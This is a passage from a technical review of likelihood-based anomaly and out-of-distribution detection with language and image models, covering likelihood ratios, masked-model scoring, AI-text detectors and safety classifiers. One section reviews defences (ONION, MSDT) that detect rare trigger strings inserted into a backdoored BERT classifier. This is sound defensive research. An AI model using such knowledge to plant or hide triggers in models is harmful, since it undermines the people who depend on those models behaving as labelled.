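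The same subtraction improves distances between embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance is, apart from a constant, −2 times the log-density of a Gaussian fitted to the normal texts. Ren and colleagues subtracted from it a second distance, computed from a large, varied collection of web text, so the difference is a form of log-likelihood ratio. For inputs to the summariser, this raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 0.799 to 0.930 on articles from 38 publishers. It also helped on most of the translation data, but it lowered the AUROC on legal text from 0.511 to 0.389. The legal text shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so it may not have been very unusual.

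### How a ratio clears a rare entry

Zhang and colleagues use a pretrained language model as the proxy and a copy of it, fine-tuned on the normal data, as p_in. Their score is

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

Fine-tuning raises the probability of texts like the normal ones, which lowers their score. For other texts it changes the probability less, or reduces it.

The example below uses three ten-token log entries with invented total surprisals. The logarithm of S is the surprisal under the fine-tuned model minus the surprisal under the pretrained model.

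| Entry | Fine-tuned surprisal | Pretrained surprisal | Perplexity, fine-tuned model | ln S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine disk check | 10 | 30 | 2.7 | −20 |
| Yearly certificate renewal | 45 | 60 | 90 | −15 |
| Intruder's command | 35 | 25 | 33 | +10 |

The renewal is legitimate, but it contains a random serial number that adds 35 to its surprisal under either model. Its perplexity is higher than the intruder's command's, so any perplexity threshold that flags the command also flags the renewal. The serial number cancels in the ratio, leaving only the entry's wording, which has a surprisal of 10 under the fine-tuned model and 25 under the pretrained one because the fine-tuning data included renewals. A threshold of 0 on the ratio flags only the command.

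Both models use the same tokens, so differences caused by the tokenizer also tend to cancel. The score takes two forward passes per text, one through each model, far fewer than PLL takes for all but the shortest texts.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned models compared

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with Llama 2, a family of left-to-right models released in 2023. The table gives AUROC. In the first three rows, the normal texts are posts from internet newsgroups. The next three rows use requests to automated assistants, and the unusual requests are for something outside the normal categories. In the last three, the models were fine-tuned only on legitimate messages and had to detect spam.

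| Normal data | Unusual data | Likelihood, 7 billion parameters | Ratio, 7 billion | Ratio, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | RTE | 0.063 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD requests | Other requests | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS requests | Other requests | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
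| CLINC150 requests | Other requests | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| SpamAssassin emails | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.941 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.992 |

The first two rows exaggerate the benefit. The likelihood is summed over the whole text, so it is higher for the short texts of SST-2 and RTE than for the long newsgroup posts. Dividing by length would remove much of this effect without a second model. The assistant requests are a better test because the normal and unusual ones come from the same kind of conversation. The difference between them is close to a semantic shift, on which perplexity did badly in 2021. The ratio raised the AUROC on all three datasets.

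Labels can still help a lot when there are many categories. On CLINC150, which has 150 normal categories, a method that used the category labels scored 0.982, compared with 0.917 for the ratio. On SNIPS, which has only five normal categories, the same method scored 0.978, compared with 0.993 for the ratio.

The ratio did worse than likelihood on text messages. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words on purpose to avoid filters, which breaks the assumption that unusual inputs are ordinary language. For example, a garbled log entry of ten tokens might have a surprisal of 80 under the fine-tuned model and 82 under the pretrained one. Its perplexity would be nearly 3,000, high enough to stand out, but ln S would be −2, so a threshold of 0 would let it pass. An engineer who expects both foreign and garbled text could flag any input that exceeds either a ratio threshold or a perplexity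 threshold, though this would cause more false alarms.

When examples of the unusual inputs are available, a model fine-tuned on them can be a better proxy for p_out. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on spam, the ratio reached at least 0.998 on all three spam datasets with the smaller Llama. The second model then estimates the real p_out, as in the lemma, but an engineer who has only normal data cannot fine-tune it this way.

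There is little evidence that larger models improve the ratio. Earlier work with GPT-2 found the ratio worse than a detector trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell similar and dissimilar texts apart. With Llama 2, the ratio beat that detector on all three sets of assistant requests, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model's scale. But they did not run GPT-2's ratio in the same experiments, and Llama 2 was also trained on far more data. In the one direct comparison of sizes, increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely changed detection on the requests and worsened it on text-message spam.

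Very short inputs are also difficult to score because they contain little evidence for either model. Zhang and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model specialised in mathematics, using mathematics problems as the normal questions and general-knowledge questions as the unusual ones. On questions from one reading test, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214. When they computed the ratio on the model's answer instead, the AUROC rose to 0.638. The specialised model often gave odd answers to the unusual questions. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated a percentage and answered 30.

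Conditioning the answer's probability on the question raised the AUROC further, to 0.739. But for a model specialised in law, it cut the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.392 on questions from the same reading test. Only the ratio for the answer by itself stayed above 0.5 in every test.

### A missing denominator in AI-text detectors

Detectors of AI-written text flag low perplexity rather than high, because language models tend to write predictable text. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found that these detectors often misclassify polished, formal writing by people. Among texts of matched length, between 74% and 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 had lower perplexity than the median text by a professional writer. A detector that relies on predictability will therefore tend to rate formal human prose as more machine-like than informal prose.

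Smirnov traces this error to an incomplete likelihood ratio. The best test would use

p(text | written by AI) / p(text | written by a person).

A perplexity detector replaces the numerator with the text's probability under a reference model and leaves out the denominator, which is the text's probability as human writing. A formal essay would have a high probability on both measures, but without the denominator, nothing offsets its high probability under the reference model.

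To test the explanation, Smirnov gradually restored the denominator, using an estimate from the reference model. At the start, a formal student essay had a 78% chance of looking more machine-like than an informal human text. With the denominator fully restored, the chance fell to 51%, so the bias against formal writing almost disappeared. The bias shrank steadily as the denominator was restored, for all three sizes of GPT-2 used as the reference model.

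A second experiment used a separate GPT-2, fine-tuned on human writing, as the denominator. The AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.992 for telling AI text from newspaper journalism, and from 0.805 to 0.907 for telling it from formal student essays. The higher figures use the best weight for the denominator, which an engineer without labelled examples would have to guess. Restoring the denominator made the scores fairer but worse at detecting text from AI models that the detector had not encountered before.

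## How well masked scores detect unusual inputs

A left-to-right model always predicts a token from the tokens before it. A masked model can predict the same token with almost all or almost none of the other tokens visible, so an engineer using one to build a detector has to choose how many tokens to mask.

### Averaging over masking rates

LogBERT, an early masked detector for system logs, hides random events in a sequence and flags any that are not among the model's top few guesses. *LAnoBERT* (Lee, Kim and Kang, 2021) argues that hiding events at random does not take full account of the sequence. Its detector uses the probabilities of the hidden tokens, which carry more information than a list of guesses because they distinguish a token that narrowly misses the list from one that is far less likely.

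Zhang, Liang and Xie (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, also use probabilities, but average them over many masking rates. Their method, MaskDiff-AD, scores text as follows:

1. Train a masked diffusion model on normal texts only.
2. Hide each token of a new text independently with probability 0.1, run the network once, and average the surprisals of the hidden tokens.
3. Repeat with 24 random masks at each of nine rates, from 0.1 to 0.9.
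4. Average all 216 results and flag the text if the average is above a threshold.

For one mask that hides m tokens, the score is

score of one mask = −(1/m) × [sum of ln p(xᵢ | visible tokens) over the m hidden tokens].

With the probabilities used earlier for "disk check passed", hiding only "check" gives 0.105, hiding "disk" and "passed" gives 0.805, and hiding all three tokens gives 1.840. The average is 0.917. The same three masks gave an ELBO estimate of −2.750 earlier, and dividing that by three tokens and reversing the sign also gives 0.917.

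MaskDiff-AD's score is therefore close to the negative ELBO per token. It differs mainly in using nine fixed masking rates, which give little weight to the stages where almost every token is hidden or visible. It takes 216 passes regardless of the text's length, while PLL takes fewer for any text under 216 tokens and a left-to-right model takes one.

The paper also offers a guarantee about false alarms. With L masking rates and K masks at each, it states that

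P(false alarm) ≤ 3 exp( −min(L, K) × (γ − μ − ε)² / (18C²) ),

where γ is the threshold, μ is the average score of normal texts under a perfect model, ε is an allowance for imperfect training, and C is the highest surprisal a token can have. A useful threshold cannot exceed C, so γ − μ − ε cannot either. With nine rates, the right-hand side is then at least 3 exp(−0.5) ≈ 1.8, and a bound above 1 says nothing about a probability. The proof also treats the scores at different rates as independent, although they come from the same text. More masks reduce the sampling noise in a text's score, but they do not make normal texts more alike. An engineer still needs held-out normal data to set the threshold.

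### Spam, news and reviews

The text experiments used an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. The methods used for comparison came from a published benchmark. DATE is a transformer trained on the normal texts to detect anomalies. LUNAR is a neural network that scores a text using its nearest neighbours among the normal texts, based on embeddings from BERT or OpenAI. The table gives AUROC.

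| Unusual texts in | MaskDiff-AD | DATE | BERT embeddings, LUNAR | OpenAI embeddings, LUNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (spam) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.842 | 0.934 |
| SMS (spam) | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| AG News | 0.760 | 0.812 | 0.769 | 0.923 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.652 | 0.945 |

MaskDiff-AD had the highest AUROC of any method on both spam collections. On text messages, its lead over DATE was larger in average precision (0.72 against 0.61) than in AUROC. Average precision is the share of flagged items that are unusual, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the unusual items. On news and reviews, MaskDiff-AD was far behind the OpenAI embeddings.

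Zhang, Liang and Xie suggest that long or semantically richer texts may need a more specialised model. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they cut news stories at 128 tokens but allowed emails 256. How the unusual texts differ from the normal ones may matter more. Spam tends to differ from ordinary messages in wording and format, while AG News is sorted by topic, so an unusual story may be written in the same style as the normal ones. Left-to-right perplexity was also weak on news topics.

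None of the methods compared with MaskDiff-AD uses a left-to-right likelihood, so these results cannot show whether masking helped. The study of pretrained and fine-tuned models described earlier allows a rough comparison on spam texts. There, the likelihood from a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.960, almost the same as the 0.957 of MaskDiff-AD, which uses a much smaller masked model trained from scratch. The task may be easy, though, and the two studies may have used different messages and split them differently.

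Masked prediction can detect odd sentences better than embeddings do. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compared RoBERTa's masked predictions with a Gaussian fitted to its embeddings, which is a Mahalanobis distance computed token by token. The test used pairs of sentences, one normal and one odd. On pairs such as prosecutors accusing "defendants" versus "sheriffs", masked prediction gave the normal word the higher probability 94% of the time, while the embeddings did no better than guessing.

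Masked prediction failed on another set, in which a hamster "lifted" a backpack instead of exploring it. It was correct 45% of the time, compared with 100% when the hamster "entertained" the backpack. Li and colleagues note that neither "explored" nor "lifted" is an expected word there. A possible event can be as unexpected as an impossible one, so surprisal does not separate them. These tests also share BLiMP's limitation of comparing two versions of one sentence.

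### What the masking rate changes

In the language of 1,000 fixed pairs, the masked score detects the mismatched pair only when one token is hidden, and the rare pair only when both are hidden. Averaging the scores from the two settings detects both pairs.

Zhang, Liang and Xie built a larger artificial example from records of 40 binary values. Each record starts with a coin flip, and every value copies the result with an 8% chance of error. In an abnormal record, one particular value copies the opposite result. When enough other values are visible to reveal the flip, an exact model gives that value an average surprisal of 0.28 in normal records and 2.33 in abnormal ones. When all the values are hidden, the average is 0.69 in both, so no model could detect the difference.

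Low rates have a different weakness because the masks may never hide the important value. At a rate of 0.1, a single random mask leaves that value visible 90% of the time, and there is a 19% chance that none of 16 masks hides it. More masks would fix this but require more passes.

Vehicle Claims is a table of real car repair records with 18 columns, such as make, price and repair cost. When MaskDiff-AD used a single masking rate, its AUROC on this table rose with the rate at first and then fell, as expected. The best rate was different on two other tables. An engineer who has only normal data cannot find the best rate by testing, so averaging over rates is a sensible default. With averaging, MaskDiff-AD had the best mean rank among 14 methods across 14 tables.

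### One token at a time or 15% at once

Pospieszny and colleagues tested the rate on log lines from three supercomputer systems. They hid either one token at a time, which gives the negative PLL per token, or a random 15%, 25% or 50% of the tokens. They compared the methods by F1 at thresholds from the 70th to the 100th percentile of normal scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged lines that are abnormal) with recall (the share of abnormal lines that are flagged).

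Hiding 15% of the tokens gave the best F1, or close to it, on all three logs. Hiding one token at a time did about as well as hiding 15% or 25%, or slightly worse, even though it required a separate model pass for every token. With 25% or 50% of the tokens hidden, F1 could drop more steeply once the threshold passed the 90th to 95th percentile.

Pospieszny and colleagues suggest that hiding several tokens together makes the model learn more about context. That does not fit their experiment, which changed the masking only during scoring. A simpler explanation is that the model was trained with 15% of tokens hidden, so scoring at that rate matched its training.

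Their abnormal lines had improbable tokens scattered throughout, which also helps random masking. If only one token in a line is odd, a single 15% mask leaves it unmasked 85% of the time. Masking one token at a time would be safer for a log in which an intruder changes one field.

Their main results were F1 scores of 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95. The reported precision is hard to reconcile with the test they describe. For the first log, BGL, the test had 97 abnormal lines and about 2,400 normal ones. A threshold at the 90th percentile should flag about 240 of the normal lines. With the reported recall of 93%, precision would be about 27%, but the paper reports 91%. The published figure would roughly fit a test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal lines. The comparison between masking rates is less affected, because all four methods used the same test.

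In the same experiments, the pretrained model's results were nearly random at every threshold before it was fine-tuned on normal log lines. A general model may therefore detect unusual inputs poorly if it is used unchanged.

### Ranking texts and locating errors

In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treated the masking rate as informative and kept the results for different rates separate. They used LLaDA to score 1,600 summaries that people had rated, divided the masking rates into ten equal bands, and compared the score from each band with the ratings.

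Scores at masking rates from 0.8 to 0.9 correlated best with relevance, meaning how well a summary covers the important content, and scores at rates below 0.1 correlated best with fluency. One plausible reason is that a low rate leaves a token's neighbours visible, so the score depends on whether the token fits locally, while a high rate leaves only scattered tokens that hint at the subject. Dream, the other masked diffusion model tested, had its best bands in similar places, but its correlation with fluency was close to zero.

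Their second task was to find mistakes in 8,431 machine translations from Chinese to English, in which human annotators had marked the errors. LLaDA repeatedly hid random tokens and filled them in again, 100 times at each of five rates. The score of a token was

revision frequency = (times the token was hidden and came back different) / (times it was hidden).

AUROC here is the chance that a token inside a marked error scores higher than a token outside one. It peaked at 0.671 with a masking rate of 0.5, while F1 peaked at 0.231 with a rate of 0.3. Liu and colleagues conclude that a moderate rate is better for ranking suspicious tokens and a lower rate is better for marking errors with a fixed threshold.

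The AUROC gain was only 0.003. The F1 result also depends on the threshold. At every masking rate, the researchers flagged any token that changed at least 20% of the time. When they instead chose thresholds on separate data, masking rates of 0.3 and 0.5 gave almost the same F1 on major errors (0.339 and 0.338).

### A likelihood ratio between two labels

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, use a masked diffusion model for both halves of a likelihood ratio. They fine-tuned LLaDA on 40,000 prompts and responses, each labelled safe or unsafe, to produce a safety classifier called LLaDA-Guard. The label is part of the visible context, and the score is

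score = ln p(text | "unsafe") − ln p(text | "safe").

To estimate each term, they hide 15% of the text, add up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens, and scale the sum up to the full length. They average the estimates from three masks per label, for six passes in total. A positive score means the text is more probable under the "unsafe" label. If the terms were −210 for "unsafe" and −214 for "safe", the score would be 4. If safe and unsafe texts were equally common, the probability of "unsafe" would then be 1/(1 + exp(−4)) ≈ 98%.

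Lek and colleagues cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma to support using the ratio. But with a single masking rate of 0.15, each term is closer to a pseudo-log-likelihood than to a log-likelihood, so the score is in effect a ratio of pseudo-likelihoods.

The table compares LLaDA-Guard with three left-to-right classifiers that predict the label directly. The first two columns show averages over six test collections. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The last column covers harmless prompts with suspicious wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

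| Classifier | F1 | Average precision | Calibration error | Harmless prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.849 | 0.927 | 0.088 | 87.9% |
| WildGuard | 0.848 | 0.927 | 0.109 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 0.828 | 0.941 | 0.138 | 80.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.781 | 0.873 | 0.095 | 94.8% |

LLaDA-Guard detects about as well as WildGuard and ranks texts slightly less well than Qwen3Guard. Its clearer advantages over both are better calibration and a lower rate of false alarms. The three classifiers differ in their training data and underlying models, so Lek and colleagues also compared two scores from LLaDA-Guard alone. Its label prediction gave an average F1 of 0.792 on five collections, and the ratio gave 0.833. This test favours the ratio, because training optimised it and not the label prediction.

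Average precision on validation data stayed near 0.93 for masking rates up to 0.4. Using more than one mask mainly improved calibration.

LLaDA-Guard was trained on labelled examples of what it has to detect, so its results are not evidence about OOD detection. A text unlike anything in either class could be extremely improbable under both labels and still score near zero, like the garbled log entry in the earlier example.

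### Masked and left-to-right scores on the same inputs

*MSDT* (Roh, Cheng and Fang, 2022) compared the two kinds of score for finding inserted words. The words were certain rare letter strings that made a tampered BERT classifier give the wrong label, and each defence tries to find and remove them before classification. ONION, the existing method, deletes each word in turn and measures how much GPT-2's perplexity falls. The paper's method, MSDT, also deletes each word in turn, but scores the remaining text by BERT's PLL and removes the word if this score is far from the average over all the deletions.

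The table shows, in percentage points, how much each method reduced the share of tampered texts that received the wrong label and how much it lowered accuracy on clean texts.

| Dataset | Strings inserted | Reduction, GPT-2 | Reduction, BERT | Accuracy lost, GPT-2 | Accuracy lost, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 84.4 | 79.5 | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| AG News | 5 | 47.7 | 78.0 | 0.4 | 11.3 |
| DBpedia | 5 | 42.3 | 84.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

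BERT did much better on DBpedia for a similar loss of accuracy. On AG News it removed more of the inserted strings but also damaged many clean texts. It is unclear how much of either result is due to the thresholds. MSDT used a different threshold for SST-2 than for the other two datasets, while the GPT-2 method used a threshold of 0 for all three. A lower threshold would have made the GPT-2 method remove more words, and it had lost little clean accuracy on AG News and DBpedia.

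The inserted strings were also among the rarest tokens in BERT's training data, which may have made them easier for BERT to detect. MSDT also requires much more computation, taking about 1,560 passes through BERT to check a text of 40 tokens, compared with 41 through GPT-2.

In their translation test, Liu and colleagues also compared LLaDA with two models scored by token surprisal. Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model with 7 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.633. XLM-R-XXL, a masked model related to RoBERTa, had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.624 with one token hidden at a time. LLaDA's AUROC was higher than both, at 0.671, but it was based on revision frequency rather than surprisal.

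LLaDA's lead over Qwen2.5 depended on where in the translation the error was.

| Position of the error | LLaDA, revision frequency | Qwen2.5, surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.659 | 0.605 |
| Middle | 0.637 | 0.558 |
| End | 0.648 | 0.526 |

The gap between the masked model and Qwen2.5 is smallest at the beginning of a text, even though context on both sides should help most there. This may be because surprisal falls along a text, which raises Qwen2.5's AUROC for early errors and lowers it for late ones. If so, the position correction suggested earlier would close part of the gap without a masked model.

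The summaries give the best evidence that the two kinds of score contain different information. The table shows each score's rank correlation with human ratings of relevance. For the combined scores, Liu and colleagues chose the band and the weights on one part of the data and tested them on another.

| Score | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 likelihood | 0.211 |
| LLaDA, best band | 0.221 |
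| Qwen2.5 and LLaDA's full score | 0.261 |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaDA's best band | 0.280 |

The combination did better than either score alone. When the researchers shuffled LLaDA's results between masking rates, the combined score's correlation fell to 0.210 on average, so the gain depended on keeping each rate's results separate. However, the full score gives a masking rate of 0.9 nine times the weight of a rate of 0.5, whereas the ordinary ELBO weights all rates equally. The advantage of one band over the full score might shrink with equal weights.

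The gain also did not extend to coherence ratings, with which the combined score correlated at 0.153, below the 0.170 of Qwen2.5 alone. Two models with different training often make different mistakes, so a second left-to-right model might have improved the relevance score too, and it would have been much faster. Qwen2.5 scored all 1,600 summaries in under five minutes, while LLaDA took almost three days with 4,000 masks per summary. Using fewer masks cut LLaDA's time to less than four hours and kept the gain.

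In all these comparisons, the models differ in more than the scoring rule.

| Comparison | Masked model | Left-to-right model | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words, Roh and colleagues | BERT | GPT-2 | Training text, tokenizer, choice of threshold, PLL against perplexity |
| Translation errors, Liu and colleagues | LLaDA, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Training text, tokenizer, revision frequency against surprisal |
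| Summary relevance, Liu and colleagues | LLaDA, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Training text, tokenizer, thousands of passes against one |

Dream is a closer match for Qwen2.5 than LLaDA is, because its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, but its results are less favourable to masking. On the translations, its best AUROC was 0.587 for major errors and 0.542 for minor ones, both below Qwen2.5's 0.633 for all errors. Its best band correlated with summary relevance at 0.202, slightly below Qwen2.5's 0.211. Combining the two models' scores still raised the correlation to 0.252.

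A fair test of the scoring rule needs a masked model and a left-to-right model with the same size, tokenizer and training text. The Ettin models (2025), which come in such pairs trained the same way, would be suitable. So would MDLM and the left-to-right model that Turok and colleagues compared with MDLM. An engineer could fine-tune both models in a pair on the same normal texts, set both thresholds at the same percentile, and compare their AUROCs separately for background and semantic shifts.

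## When a better likelihood estimate makes a better detector

If one score detects unusual texts better than another, even with a matched pair of models, any of four errors could be the reason. Sampling noise is the variation between repeated estimates for the same text, such as ELBO estimates from different random masks. Bias is a systematic gap between the average estimate and the model's log-likelihood. Misfit is the difference between the model's distribution and the real distribution of normal text. The fourth error is that likelihood may be the wrong quantity, so that even the true probabilities would rank inputs wrongly. A better estimator for the same model can remove only noise and bias.

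### The four errors in numbers

Suppose a detector scores texts by their average surprisal per token. The exact scores follow a bell curve around 3 for normal texts and around 4 for unusual ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between a random unusual score and a random normal one has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

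AUROC = Φ(1 / √0.5) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 doubles both variances, so AUROC falls to Φ(1) = 0.841. Averaging several draws divides the noise variance by the number of draws.

| Draws averaged | AUROC | Unusual texts caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 41% |
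| 16 | 0.915 | 62% |
| Exact score | 0.921 | 64% |

Noise of this size is realistic. In the trials by Sahoo and colleagues, ELBO estimates from ten random masks had a standard deviation of 0.56 nats per token. The last column shows that noise reduces detection the most when an engineer can tolerate few false alarms, and that using 16 draws recovers nearly all of that loss.

A constant bias moves both curves equally, so AUROC stays at 0.921 and the detector works as well as before if the engineer sets the threshold with the same estimator. A bias that lowers only the unusual texts' scores by 0.5 halves the distance between the curves and reduces AUROC to 0.760. The original PLL probably introduces this kind of bias by inflating the likelihoods of split words. If a bias instead raises only the unusual texts' scores by 0.5, AUROC rises to 0.983, and switching to an exact score would make the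 detector worse. The ELBO's gap always adds to a text's surprisal, so a larger gap for unusual texts would help a detector.

Model misfit can have the same effect on AUROC as noise. If the model's score for each text has a fixed error, and these errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 across texts, AUROC is again 0.841. But averaging over draws does not reduce these errors, because each text's error is the same on every draw.

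The last error can make a more accurate likelihood estimate a worse detector. If unusual texts have exact scores around 2 instead of 4, AUROC is 0.079. Adding the same noise as before raises it to 0.159, so the noisy score detects better than the exact one, although both are useless with the usual threshold.

Zhang, Liang and Xie's theory of MaskDiff-AD, the masked detector described earlier, separates two of these errors. Noise is the difference between the sampled score and its average over all possible masks, and misfit is the difference between that average and its value under the true conditional probabilities. Their bound on missed anomalies assumes that there is no misfit and that anomalies have a higher average score than normal inputs under the true conditionals. The bound therefore accounts for noise but not for the errors that more masks cannot fix.

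### Misfit measured against a known grammar

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, so researchers cannot usually measure misfit directly. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, used an artificial language instead. From 500,000 sentences in books, they derived a probabilistic grammar, a set of about 2.5 million weighted rules for building sentences. They generated 7.5 million sentences from it and trained small transformers on them, with 10 to 16 million parameters. The grammar gives the true probability of each word, given either the words before it or all the other words in the sentence. Each token is a whole word, so splitting words into pieces cannot distort the scores.

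The table compares the models with the true distribution, using pseudo-perplexities for the masked models. The last column gives the share of the variation in the true log-probabilities that the model's log-probabilities account for.

| Model | Type | True value | Model's value | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked | 63.9 | 71.9 | 92.7% |
| DeBERTa | Masked | 63.9 | 71.1 | 93.0% |
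| GPT-2 | Left to right | 183.1 | 192.8 | 97.0% |
| OPT | Left to right | 183.1 | 194.2 | 96.7% |

Both kinds of model came close to the true probabilities, but the left-to-right models were closer. DeBERTa's average surprisal was ln(71.1/63.9) ≈ 0.11 nats per token above the minimum, and GPT-2's was 0.05 above it. The left-to-right figures are less certain because calculating the true probabilities was so slow that Jumelet and Zuidema used a sample of only 1,100 tokens.

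The logarithms of the true values are 5.21 and 4.16, so the true negative PLL is about 1.05 nats per token below the true surprisal. This difference is a rough estimate of the dual total correlation, the shared information that PLL omits, and it is about ten times DeBERTa's misfit. In this language, PLL therefore differs from the log-likelihood mainly because it measures a different quantity, so training a better masked model would not close the gap.

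More training data reduced misfit in both kinds of model. The masked models stopped improving at about 500,000 sentences, while the left-to-right models continued to improve.

All the test sentences came from the same grammar as the training sentences, so the study measures misfit only on normal text. Detection also depends on misfit on unusual text. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that ordinary validation cannot show misfit on unusual data, because it uses held-out data from the normal distribution. The paper gives the example of fitting a single bell curve to data with almost no values near 0. The best-fitting curve peaks at 0, so it assigns the highest likelihood to a highly atypical value.

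Researchers could also use a grammar with known probabilities to test detection directly. They could generate unusual sentences from a second grammar and compare the AUROC of the model's scores with that of the true probabilities. The difference would show how much the model's misfit lowers AUROC.

### Exact likelihoods that fail on images

The best-known failures of likelihood involve images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a network that computes exact likelihoods, on the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. They then gave it pictures of house numbers from SVHN. They also trained Glow on pictures of clothing and gave it handwritten digits. The table shows the average surprisal in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one number in the image, such as the amount of red in a pixel.

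| Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Clothing | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

The foreign images had higher likelihoods in both tests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a difference of 1.075 bits per dimension makes a typical house-number image about 3,300 bits less surprising than a typical held-out photograph.

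Glow's likelihoods have no sampling noise and none of an ELBO's bias, so a better estimator could not have helped. PixelCNN, which predicts an image's pixels one at a time, much as a left-to-right model predicts tokens, failed in the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. Stopping early would not have helped either, because the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

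Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the pixel values. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Making images greyer, which reduces their variation, raised their likelihood further, and images of a single colour scored highest. When they trained Glow on house numbers instead, the photographs did not get the higher likelihood.

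For example, suppose a normal input consists of 100 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared distance from the centre, which is the sum of the squares, is then close to 100. If the numbers in an unusual input have a standard deviation of 0.5, its squared distance is close to 25. The log-density falls by half the squared distance, so it is higher for the unusual input by about (100 − 25)/2 = 37.5. A detector that flags low density would pass every input of this kind.

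Repetitive text has a similar effect in language models, as the sentence pairs tested by Arora and colleagues showed.

### The typical-set explanation

In the model with 100 numbers, the exact centre has the highest density, but almost no normal input lies near it. Nearly all lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 10, because the shell has so much more volume. This shell is the typical set, the inputs whose surprisal is close to the distribution's average surprisal. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose flagging anything outside it, whether its surprisal is too high or too low. For a batch of M inputs, they calculate

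gap = | average surprisal of the M inputs − average surprisal of the training inputs |.

They then draw many batches of the same size from held-out normal data, calculate each batch's gap, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. With one input per batch, this is close to the earlier suggestion to flag both unusually high and unusually low perplexity.

The table shows what share of the batches of foreign images the test flagged. The test also wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of the normal batches in these four settings. NotMNIST is a collection of images of letters, and ImageNet is a large, varied collection of photographs.

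| Model and training images | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Large batches make detection much easier because averaging reduces the effect of variation between individual images. Most text detectors must judge one input at a time, so the M = 2 column is the closest guide, and it is weak. An engineer monitoring logs could average the scores of all entries from one machine or session, but the average might then hide a single malicious entry.

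In the last row, PixelCNN gave the clothing and the letters almost the same distribution of likelihoods, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them, even with larger batches. Glow separated them with batches of 25, so the failure depended on the model as well as the data.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises the typicality test and reports that the new version works well in the settings where likelihood had failed. The paper concludes that those failures are not clear evidence of a badly fitted model. On this view, even a perfect model might give images of house numbers a high likelihood.

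### The case for model error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no score can beat guessing on every kind of unusual input, even if it uses the true distribution of normal inputs. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 different log lines are equally common in normal use, and an intruder always produces the same one of them. The intruder's entries have the same likelihood as the normal ones, so likelihood does no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5. An engineer therefore has to decide which unusual inputs matter before judging whether a score is good.

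They then show that if normal and unusual inputs overlap, a wrong model can detect the unusual ones better than a perfect model can. Here is an invented example with three kinds of log entry.

| Entry | Share of normal entries | Share of intruder's entries | Wrong model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk check | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Password change | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Backup | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

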